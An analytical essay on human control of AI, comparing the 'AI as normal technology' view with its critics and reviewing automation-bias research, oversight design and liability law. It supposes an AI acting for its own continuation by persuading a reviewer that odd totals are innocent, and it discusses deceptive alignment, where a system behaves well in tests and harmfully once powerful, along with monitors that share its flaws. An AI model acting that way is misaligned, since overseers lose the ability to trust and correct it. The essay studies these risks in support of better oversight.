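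Narayanan and Kapoor add newer ideas from AI safety research, such as using language models to judge an agent's proposed actions and simple, reliable AI systems to oversee more capable ones. Most of the controls in the middle range work even if nobody knows a model's real aims. But a rival that gains by dropping human approval could also gain by dropping the one-hour hold, so competitors may not keep these controls. This is hardest to predict for armed forces, which Narayanan and Kapoor leave out of their analysis.

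### Jobs in control

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI, which includes specifying exactly what a system should do, monitoring it and dealing with its failures. They compare this change to the Industrial Revolution. Most jobs before it involved manual labour, while factory workers now program robots, monitor assembly lines and respond when equipment breaks down.

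In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) compares knowledge workers to crane operators, who remain in control while the crane does the heavy lifting. His main example is software engineering, which he divides into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone understands well enough to take responsibility for. AI speeds up the writing, which was perhaps a third of the work. If AI made that third ten times faster and changed nothing else, the whole job would still take 70% as long as before, and engineers would spend about 95% of that time on deciding and delivering.

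In this forecast, people still have authority, accountability and plenty of work. Whether they have control depends on how well they understand what the AI produces. A crane operator can see the load, but an engineer who receives 10,000 lines of code from an AI agent may have no similar way to see what the code does.

In the transcript, which he published in his and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan himself warns that companies want people to use agents as black boxes and that people who do so will gradually give up control. He also advises against using AI for a task before mastering it, because whatever skill one has will fade. He spends about ten hours a week learning new topics and ways of working, which is more time than the refund clerk is likely to get.

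### Paperclips and errands

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the thought experiment of the paperclip maximiser, an AI system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It works out that power and resources would help, acquires as much of both as it can, and eventually turns even the resources people need to survive into paperclips. The danger comes from misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues something other than what its developer or user intended, rather than from ill will.

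Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no organisation would give such a system the chance. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took this literally, it might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Rojas's example of the passenger in a hurry to reach the airport illustrates the same problem, but Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic, because they think people would notice a machine's lack of common sense early, while the stakes are low.

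The AI Futures Project, best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon transforms the world, thinks this gives too much credit to the companies that deploy AI. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* offers a counterexample in Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In the group's account, the company released an untested update in 2025 that told Grok to avoid political correctness. Grok took the instruction too literally, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. The company could evidently still switch Grok off, so the episode was not a loss of control in the strict sense, but it is evidence against the assumption that a system must prove reliable in minor tasks before it reaches a large audience.

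A more sophisticated system might deliberately appear aligned in tests and early use, then behave harmfully once it has enough power. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they treat it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, and advances in AI that make deception possible also help developers detect it. A system that fooled its developers would still face access controls, financial checks and other defences that do not depend on its honesty.

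Deception does make a passed test weaker evidence of safety. Suppose that one system in 100 would do serious harm if it had real authority. If early tests expose 90% of such systems, a system that passes has about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. If the dangerous systems recognise the tests and only 10% of them are exposed, the chance is about 0.9%, close to the 1% chance without testing.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since endorsed a more cautious view of testing in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a November 2025 statement in Asterisk that they wrote with members of the AI Futures Project and the researcher Nicholas Carlini. Both sides expect AI systems to remain misaligned, often in ways that evaluations do not detect. They advise people to treat every system as possibly misaligned and to withhold any power that would make misalignment catastrophic. This greatly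 weakens the argument from the errand robot, because limits on access have to protect people even from a system that has passed every test.

### Forecasting and persuasion

People maintain the limits on an AI system, so a system that could easily outwit them or persuade them not to pause it would be hard to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will have such an advantage, and they make two testable predictions. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when the people work in teams with simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They argue that much of the error in both areas is unavoidable and that human performance is already near the limit.

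The AI Futures Project sees no reason to put the limit on forecasting ability at the human level. It suggests that anyone who had placed the limit in 1980 would have placed it at the level of professional pundits. Then, around 1985, the researcher Philip Tetlock began to study forecasting systematically and identified a small group of unusually good forecasters. Around 2015 the forecasting website Metaculus developed better ways to combine many people's predictions.

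Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in September 2025. They argued that expert teams with fairly simple tools can already make forecasts almost as good as the available information allows, so vast amounts of computation would not give a machine the decisive advantage it has in chess. They added that they had never meant there was a fixed limit on how well people can forecast, since better polls and training improve human forecasts and AI may help too.

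An AI system has since won one of Metaculus's seasonal cups. This is some evidence against the prediction but does not settle it, because luck affects the results of a single season and the prediction is specifically about geopolitical questions and trained teams. Narayanan and Kapoor also never specified how large a lead would be meaningful. Their clarification makes the prediction harder to refute, because better AI tools can now improve the human side as well. A fair test would give an AI system and a trained team the same geopolitical questions, with the team's tools and the winning margin agreed in advance.

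The evidence on persuasion is stronger. Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

Narayanan and Kapoor could object that giving to charity is not against the giver's interest. They made much the same objection in 2025 to an experiment in which participants could give up a £20 bonus to charity, since people often donate voluntarily. By that standard, their literal prediction remains untested, but the donation result undermines their reason for it. A machine did nearly three times as well as professional canvassers, so the canvassers could not have been close to the limit of what persuasion can do.

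The condition about self-interest also makes the prediction less useful for judging whether people will stay in control. An agent trying to keep running would only need to convince the clerk that the odd totals on her screen had an innocent explanation, which it could do without persuading her to harm herself.

### How quickly do organisations hand work to AI?

Slow adoption would give people time to learn how to control each new use of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades, as it did with electricity, which barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their factories around production lines. They think generative AI may be following a similar course. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used it, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of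 working hours.

The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest adopters determine how quickly AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Many people started using AI without waiting for their employers to approve it.

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor object that such figures show who uses AI but not how much or for what. An American Medical Association survey found that a majority of doctors used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. When GPT-5 was released in 2025, ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, had been available for almost a year, but fewer than 1% of users had used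 them on any given day.

Newer figures also look gradual. On the same US Census Bureau question, the share of firms that use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. At six percentage points a year, it would take almost five more years to reach half of all firms, although new technologies seldom spread at a steady rate. But this share is a poor measure of how much firms delegate to AI, because a firm that drafts emails with AI counts the same as one that lets an agent move money.

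Narayanan attributes the delay more specifically to unreliable agents. His team at Princeton tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might complete the same 70% of tasks correctly every time, in which case the retailer could safely give it only those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably on three refunds in ten. None of the agent benchmarks his team looked at distinguishes between these cases. Poor reliability is a good reason to keep people involved for now, but that reason will weaken if reliability catches up.

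Control may also depend less on the average firm than on the exceptions, because a few organisations could hand a great deal of authority to AI systems while most of the economy lagged behind. Another rebuttal, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that a slow transformation can still differ in kind from earlier ones.

Slow adoption also does not protect anyone from people who use AI to attack, because an attacker need not wait for organisations to adopt anything. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this in their May 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had asked whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026). By their account, Thompson agreed with them about jobs but thought the dangers justified extraordinary government action. They propose better defences and faster recovery across society, which they call resilience. In cybersecurity, that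 would include testing the systems of hospitals, schools and power grids for weaknesses. They argue that restrictions on powerful models would help for only a few months, until similar models became widely available.

### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without aligning it, and that doing so "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The AI Futures Project agrees that audits, monitoring and similar controls are useful while AI systems are close to human level, because they give people time to find something better, but it doubts that these controls will work for long after that.

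The group argues that ordinary computer security can assume that attackers have limited resources and that the defender's own software, such as a spam filter, isn't working against the defender. An intelligence agency facing a hostile state can't assume either, so it worries about the loyalty of its staff as well as the strength of its passwords. A highly capable AI system with aims of its own would resemble a disloyal employee with a hostile state's resources. The analogy is a fair argument that control would need to become much stricter, but it applies only if AI systems become that capable and acquire such aims.

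Narayanan and Kapoor think the rebuttal mostly doesn't address their argument. Much of it relies on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, but they think the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the systems. They admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if such self-improvement happens.

The two sides also disagree about what to do while the risk is uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project responds that some people in early March 2020 dismissed a COVID-19 pandemic as too speculative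 to worry about, and that waiting for certainty was a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prioritize reducing the uncertainty, not to ignore the risk. But that research takes time, and until it is done, any policy has to rest on some assumption about the risk.

By July 2026 Narayanan was stressing how much depends on people's choices. Some people imagine a future in which misaligned AI systems own and run companies and hire and fire workers. Narayanan said in his keynote that such a future would be catastrophic for human dignity and democratic government even if the systems were perfectly aligned. He argued that people should prevent it through policy and politics, which he called hard work with no guarantee of success. He was describing what people should do more than predicting what they will do. If companies that hand decisions to AI do better than those that don't, it will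 take laws to stop the practice, and his own complaints about American policymaking give little reason to expect such laws soon.

Both camps agree that strong AGI within the next decade would count against the normal view. In Asterisk, they define strong AGI as AI systems that can learn, adapt, act autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if anyone develops and deploys such systems in that time, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. According to a commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan also said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

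*At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their main essays, includes *Up the Stack*, a July 2026 piece by Narayanan and Akash Kapur about the risk that businesses become locked in to AI suppliers. A locked-in business would still have the authority to drop an AI system but might find it very hard to do so.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from August, presents early evidence from two case studies, which Kirgis and colleagues reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave AI agents questions that researchers had already studied but whose answers were not yet public, so the agents could not look them up. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and agents that do research badly could still be hard to stop. But the outcome fits Narayanan's expectation that AI will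 take over easily checked technical work long before it can replace human judgement.

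## Do human reviewers catch a machine's mistakes?

Human reviewers catch some of a machine's mistakes but miss many that they had the information to catch. Psychologists have studied the problem since the 1990s, first with cockpit computers, then with partly automated cars and now with chatbots. Much of their work concerns automation bias. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn that this bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system.

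Reviewers also miss mistakes for more ordinary reasons. Their attention fades when a machine is rarely wrong. Some have too little time for each case, or see the machine's answer without the facts behind it. Disagreeing is also risky, because someone who objects to a system that is usually right will often be mistaken and will have delayed the work unnecessarily.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people who must approve every action will either stop checking properly or make their firm too slow to compete. The experiments give considerable support to the first half of that prediction, though people review well under some conditions.

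### Cockpits and cars

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared students who flew a simple flight simulator with a computer that monitored the instruments and students who flew without one. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), all 80 students had gauges that never failed, and the researchers told them so. The researchers also warned the half who had the computer that it could make mistakes.

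*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, describes a matching experiment in more detail. Each student used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marker on the map, which happened 100 times over eight flights. The computer announced most of these events, but it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

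Students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Students obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although a look at the gauges or the map would have exposed the mistake. Nine of the 39 students in this part of the analysis obeyed all six, and only one obeyed none.

The students underestimated the computer's accuracy, guessing on average that it was right about 81% of the time when it was right 94% of the time. They still obeyed most of its wrong instructions. Students made fewer errors of both kinds if they thought it gave wrong instructions more often, and more errors if they felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map.

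The computer still improved the students' overall scores. Those who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who didn't. The published paper's abstract says that people without the computer did better, but in Skitka's NASA figures this is true only for events where the computer failed. A manager who looked only at the overall scores would have good reason to keep the computer, and would not notice that its users were 13 times as likely as the other students to miss a problem it failed to announce.

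Trained pilots did no better in a related test that Aviation Today describes. During simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, a false engine-fire message appeared on a cockpit display. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire.

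People may miss a machine's mistakes because they stop looking. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), a study by researchers at Volvo Cars, tested whether keeping drivers' eyes on the road would be enough to prevent crashes. In three test-track experiments, 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had been told explicitly about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

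Victor and colleagues conclude that a driver has to understand that he needs to act, not just see the object. After the car had driven faultlessly for half an hour, these drivers apparently expected it to deal with the object itself. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019), a follow-up study of 54 of the drivers, found that some patterns of behaviour earlier in the drive were associated with crashing. The refund clerk could likewise see an odd total on her dashboard and assume that the agent had a good reason for it.

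### Advice from a chatbot

Cockpit computers of the 1990s gave short instructions, but a chatbot can give reasons. Those reasons might help a reviewer spot a mistake, or they might convince her that a wrong answer is right.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave of the Wharton School report three experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. Participants answered reasoning questions based on a test that tempts people towards a wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

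In the first experiment, people without the chatbot answered about 46% of the questions correctly, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. People with access to it got 71% right when it was correct and about 31% right when it was wrong. When they opened the chat, they followed wrong advice about 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot also made them more confident, even when its answers were wrong.

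Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. It was somewhat less common across all three experiments. Kyle Orland's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* reports that participants accepted 73.2% of faulty answers and overruled 19.7%. The second experiment put people under time pressure, and the third paid them for each correct answer and gave them feedback. Both changes affected performance, but a faulty chatbot still lowered accuracy.

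These participants were answering a quiz and hadn't been hired to check a machine. A professional reviewer has more reason to be careful. But she probably also has hundreds more cases to get through, and these participants could have worked out the right answer themselves with a little arithmetic.

Feedback made a large difference in four experiments by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 hard questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to rely on the helpful assistant 67% of the time and on the unhelpful one only 21% of the time. Without feedback, the assistant that was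 always wrong still persuaded people 48% of the time, and the one that was always right did no better, at 38%.

The difficulty of the questions helps explain this. In a trial run, people got only 47% of them right, no better than guessing between the two options. They could judge the assistant only by the answers that the researchers showed them or withheld.

Feedback probably worked better in Jones and colleagues' study than in Shaw and Nave's because it taught people a simple rule, which was to ignore an assistant that was always wrong. People who learn that a chatbot is wrong now and then still have to work out when. Anyone who reviews a fairly good system has the same problem.

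### Is a person with AI better than AI alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) bears on whether people gain more from good advice than they lose from bad advice. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, so the paper mostly covers humans in the loop.

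They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two average scores by how widely individual scores vary. People with AI did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The first result is encouraging for someone deciding whether to give doctors an AI tool, but the second matters more for judging whether a reviewer will improve a machine's decisions.

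People and AI working together did better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Two tasks from one of the experiments show how this happens. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people who saw the AI's answer 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 55% of the time, and people who saw the AI's answer 69%. People therefore corrected 17 more of the AI's answers than they changed from right to wrong in every 100 bird pictures, but corrected four fewer than they changed from right to wrong in every 100 hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

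Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update for generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which uses AI agents to find and analyse new studies. It reports 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the results could be used for the second comparison, because few experimenters had tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the agents may have made mistakes that nobody has found. Still, the results agree with those of the earlier analysis, which included almost none of the same papers.

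Neither analysis is enough to determine whether a reviewer is worth having, because average accuracy counts a mislabelled bird and a missed engine fire equally. A reviewer who wrongly overrides ten trivial decisions and prevents one disaster lowers the average, but most organisations would be glad to employ her.

### How much can one reviewer check?

The experiments mostly gave people enough time, which many workplaces do not. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or just under 15 seconds per answer. The refund clerk had about as long at the start. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of answer that the AI marked badly, or to concentrate on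 borderline cases. The researchers studied what reviewers need and did not measure how many errors the participants caught, but simple arithmetic supports the participants' preference.

Suppose the retailer lets its agent change delivery addresses, exchange goods and pay suppliers as well as issue refunds. The agent now takes 10,000 actions a day, and 50 of them (0.5%) are wrong. A reviewer needs 30 seconds to check an action and catches 60% of the errors. Checking every action would take 83 hours a day, which would require more than ten full-time reviewers, and they would still miss 20 errors.

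The retailer decides to check a random 5% instead, which takes about four hours. The 500 actions in the sample contain 2.5 errors on average, and the reviewer catches 1.5 of them. On roughly one day in five she catches none. An error comes up about once every 200 actions, or every hour and 40 minutes, so her attention probably drifts.

She will also raise false alarms. If she wrongly questions just 5% of the correct actions, she makes about 25 mistaken objections a day along with her 1.5 good ones. Around 94% of her objections are wrong, even though she judges each case fairly well, because correct actions far outnumber errors. Colleagues will get tired of answering her objections, and she will probably learn to object less and so miss more real errors, which an employer might mistake for carelessness.

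The same four hours can do far more good if the retailer chooses what she sees. Suppose 500 of the daily actions are irreversible payments to suppliers, and a mistake in one costs $1,000 on average. A mistake in any other action costs $10, because the retailer can usually fix it. If supplier payments go wrong as often as other actions, the 50 daily errors cost $2,975, of which $2,500 comes from the 2.5 wrong payments.

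| What the reviewer checks | Time per day | Errors caught | Damage prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 83 hours | 30 | $1,785 |
| A random 5% | 4 hours | 1.5 | $89 |
| The 500 irreversible payments | 4 hours | 1.5 | $1,500 |

The reviewer catches no more errors than before, but the ones she catches are the expensive ones. This works only if the payments are held until she has checked them.

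The retailer could also send her the actions most likely to be wrong, such as orders with missing records. If the riskiest 500 actions contained half of the 50 errors, she would catch 15 a day instead of 1.5. Nearly 40% of her objections would then be right, so people would have a reason to listen to her.

A serious drawback of targeting is that she learns nothing about the other 9,500 actions. If the agent starts making a new kind of mistake there, the rules that choose her cases may never pick it up. The retailer should therefore reserve some of her time for a random sample. At 50 random actions a day, she would see about five errors in a month of 20 working days at the usual error rate. If the rate rose to 5%, she would see about 50, and the increase would be hard to overlook.

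### Does a human reviewer make a bad system look acceptable?

A weak reviewer may do harm even if she never makes a decision worse. In a 2022 article, the researcher Ben Green argued that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms rest on an untested assumption that people can provide it. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes his conclusion that such policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and avoid accountability for the harm. In his view, the policies make using those algorithms look legitimate.

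A welfare office might want to use a program that scores claimants for fraud, although critics have shown that the scores are often wrong. The office promises that a caseworker will check every score, which makes the objection much weaker. But the caseworker has only a few minutes per file and follows the scores. When someone wrongly loses benefits, the office says that a person made the decision. Without that promise, the office might have had to fix the program or give it up.

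The experiments strongly support Green's doubts about whether people can oversee algorithms, but they do not show his other claim, that agencies adopt worse algorithms because they can promise human review. To establish that, researchers would need to study how agencies choose their systems and what they would have bought if the law had not accepted a reviewer as a safeguard.

Wilson and colleagues make the same complaint about companies and academics. They use the term "humanwashing", after greenwashing, for cases where writers and vendors mention a "human in the loop" to make a system look safe but leave out what that person can actually do. They point to an incentive in European data protection law, where some rights apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. An organisation may escape the corresponding duties by adding a person, although the British regulator says that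 person's input must be meaningful.

They also object to the word "loop". In control engineering, a sensor sends information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machine, and a human operator can be part of that circuit. An AI system that scores loan applications has no such circuit, because its decision goes out to the applicant and does not come back. People also say "in the loop" when they only mean keeping a colleague informed. So the phrase can suggest that someone is able to control a system when they are only told what it does.

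The point about language is fair but minor, because a company could drop the word "loop" and still employ a reviewer who has no time to review. Wilson and colleagues also overstate the 2024 meta-analysis when they infer from it that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. It found that people working with a stronger AI did worse than that AI alone but better than people without AI, as with the hotel reviews, where accuracy rose from 55% to 69%. Wilson and colleagues give better practical advice, which is to ask what effect the human in the loop has and what evidence there is for it.

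Defenders of oversight accept much of this. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, admit that poorly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. But they argue that oversight involves more than correcting single outputs as they appear, and that it often needs several layers to be effective. They describe three layers in a hospital where AI looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist corrects a wrong result for a particular patient, a developer watches for a gradual decline in the AI's accuracy and retrains it, and a compliance officer can use reports from patients to insist on retraining.

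They also distinguish three levels of success. At the lowest, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. At the next, the person detects the AI's errors and decides whether to override it. At the highest, the person and the AI together outperform either alone, which most combinations in the meta-analyses failed to do. On this view, a reviewer can be useful without reaching the highest level if she makes harm less likely or less severe.

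This is a reasonable reply to anyone who wants to abolish human review, but it does not answer Green, because an organisation can have three layers of oversight on paper as easily as one. The framework came out of a 2025 research seminar, and Gaube and colleagues say researchers still have to find out what makes oversight effective. Until they do, an organisation that relies on reviewers, as Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems, should have to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

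The retailer could do this cheaply by slipping 20 actions it knows are wrong into the reviewer's 500 each day, making sure none of them takes effect, and counting how many she catches. If she catches 12, the assumed rate of 60% is about right, but if she catches two, the rate is closer to 10% and her review provides little protection. Telling her at the end of the day which ones she missed would also give her the kind of feedback that helped people in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

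### Where review works

People review best when they know something the machine does not. The bird pictures are one example, and breast screening is another. In the MASAI trial in Sweden, AI software scored each mammogram for risk, and the score decided whether one radiologist or two would read it. Women in the comparison group had the usual two readers and no AI. The radiologists who worked with AI found more cancers and did far fewer readings.

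This arrangement is much better than the refund clerk's because a radiologist can examine the image itself, has years of training in exactly this task, and gives the doubtful cases extra attention. But the software also helped the radiologists by marking suspicious areas, so the result measures how radiologists and software performed together and cannot show how many of the software's mistakes the radiologists caught.

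Splitting the work also seems to help in general. In the 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task than when both did all of it. The experimenters did not randomly assign these arrangements across the studies, so other features of the tasks may explain the difference. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger improvements over people working alone, although the 2024 analysis had found no such benefit.

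Some obvious remedies do little. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students fly the simulator alone or in pairs. Some read the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the computer, and some learned in training that they must check each one. Neither the prompt, nor the order to check, nor a second crew member made a significant difference. Only teaching students about automation bias and the two kinds of error it causes helped. Those students obeyed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after the normal training. But they missed just as many of the events that the computer failed to announce, perhaps because it is easier to doubt an instruction than to notice that one is missing.

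Airlines train pilots in the ways that each kind of automation can fail, according to a Financial Times column republished in The Straits Times as *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. They also encourage pilots to fly by hand now and then to keep their skills. Few office workers who review AI get anything similar.

Singapore has tried to reduce how many decisions people need to review. In January 2026 it launched a governance framework for AI agents, which an opinion article on the Norwegian technology site Digi.no presents as a model for Norway. Under the framework, people approve an agent's work only at critical or irreversible steps instead of watching it all the time. Technical limits keep each agent within a clear mandate, and "watchdog agents" raise an alarm when it behaves unusually.

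The retailer's review of supplier payments applies the same idea on a small scale. A reviewer who gets ten requests a day can read the contract behind each one. But someone has to decide in advance which steps are critical, and an agent can do a lot of damage through the other steps. The faulty agent that pays 40 extra refunds an hour would never reach a checkpoint, because each payment is small and reversible. A watchdog agent might detect the pattern, unless it runs on the same model and accepts the same bad claims.

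## Who answers when an automated decision does harm?

If the refund agent pays 320 wrongful refunds in a day and nobody notices, the retailer bears the loss. It can't sue or fine the agent, because AI systems have no legal personality, the status that allows a person or company to own property, sign contracts and owe damages. When an automated decision harms someone, courts and regulators therefore look for a person or organisation behind it, and someone has to answer for the result even if nobody could have stopped it. This is probably the strongest part of the case that people stay in charge of AI.

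Legislators could make AI systems legally responsible for harm, as they have done with companies, which are not human either. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The Commission did not take up the idea, and Idaho and Utah have since passed laws that rule out legal personality for AI. An AI system also has no money, so a customer who won a case against the refund agent itself would collect nothing, while the retailer would keep whatever it had earned by using the agent.

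### An airline's chatbot and a government's debts

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline came close to arguing that its software should be held responsible for its own statements. Jake Moffatt had booked flights after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on Air Canada's website had said that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

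Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by its representatives, including its chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He rejected this "remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

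The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada argued its case badly. It relied on contract terms that it never produced. It also never explained how the chatbot worked, so it is unclear whether an employee scripted the wrong answer in advance. Rivers did not need to know this to find that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate. He did not ask whether anyone at the airline could have predicted the answer or stopped it before Moffatt read it.

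Robodebt, an Australian government scheme, did far more damage with much simpler software. From 2015 to 2019 the government used it to find people who had received too much in welfare benefits. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost her job and claimed benefits for six months, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. Unless she could find old payslips to prove otherwise, the government would demand money back. Officials had previously checked about 20,000 such discrepancies a year by hand, but the automated scheme reached 20,000 a week.

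In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no legal basis for debts calculated this way. In June 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement of a class action. He found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The government agreed to refund that money, drop the remaining claims and pay a further A$112 million. In September 2025, after a royal commission uncovered evidence of what senior officials knew, it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

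Individual officials faced much lighter consequences. The Australian Public Service Commission found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had breached the service's code of conduct 97 times, but it could not punish those who had already left. People had control over Robodebt throughout and failed to use it. Nobody could plausibly blame an unpredictable machine, because anyone could have worked out by hand what the averaging would do.

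### Legal duties and their dates

Moffatt and the Australian claimants relied on law much older than AI. Newer rules deal with automated decisions directly, and some require a person to take part. Of the four below, only the first was in full effect before December 2026.

| Rule | Who has the duty | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that decide about people by automated means | No significant decision by software alone, with exceptions | May 2018 |
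| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Human oversight by people able to do it | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software developers | Compensation for harm from defects, without proof of fault | Products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| California's SB 947 | Employers | No discipline or dismissal by software alone | 1 July 2027 |

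Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for a person or affect them to a similar degree. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene, put their case and contest the outcome.

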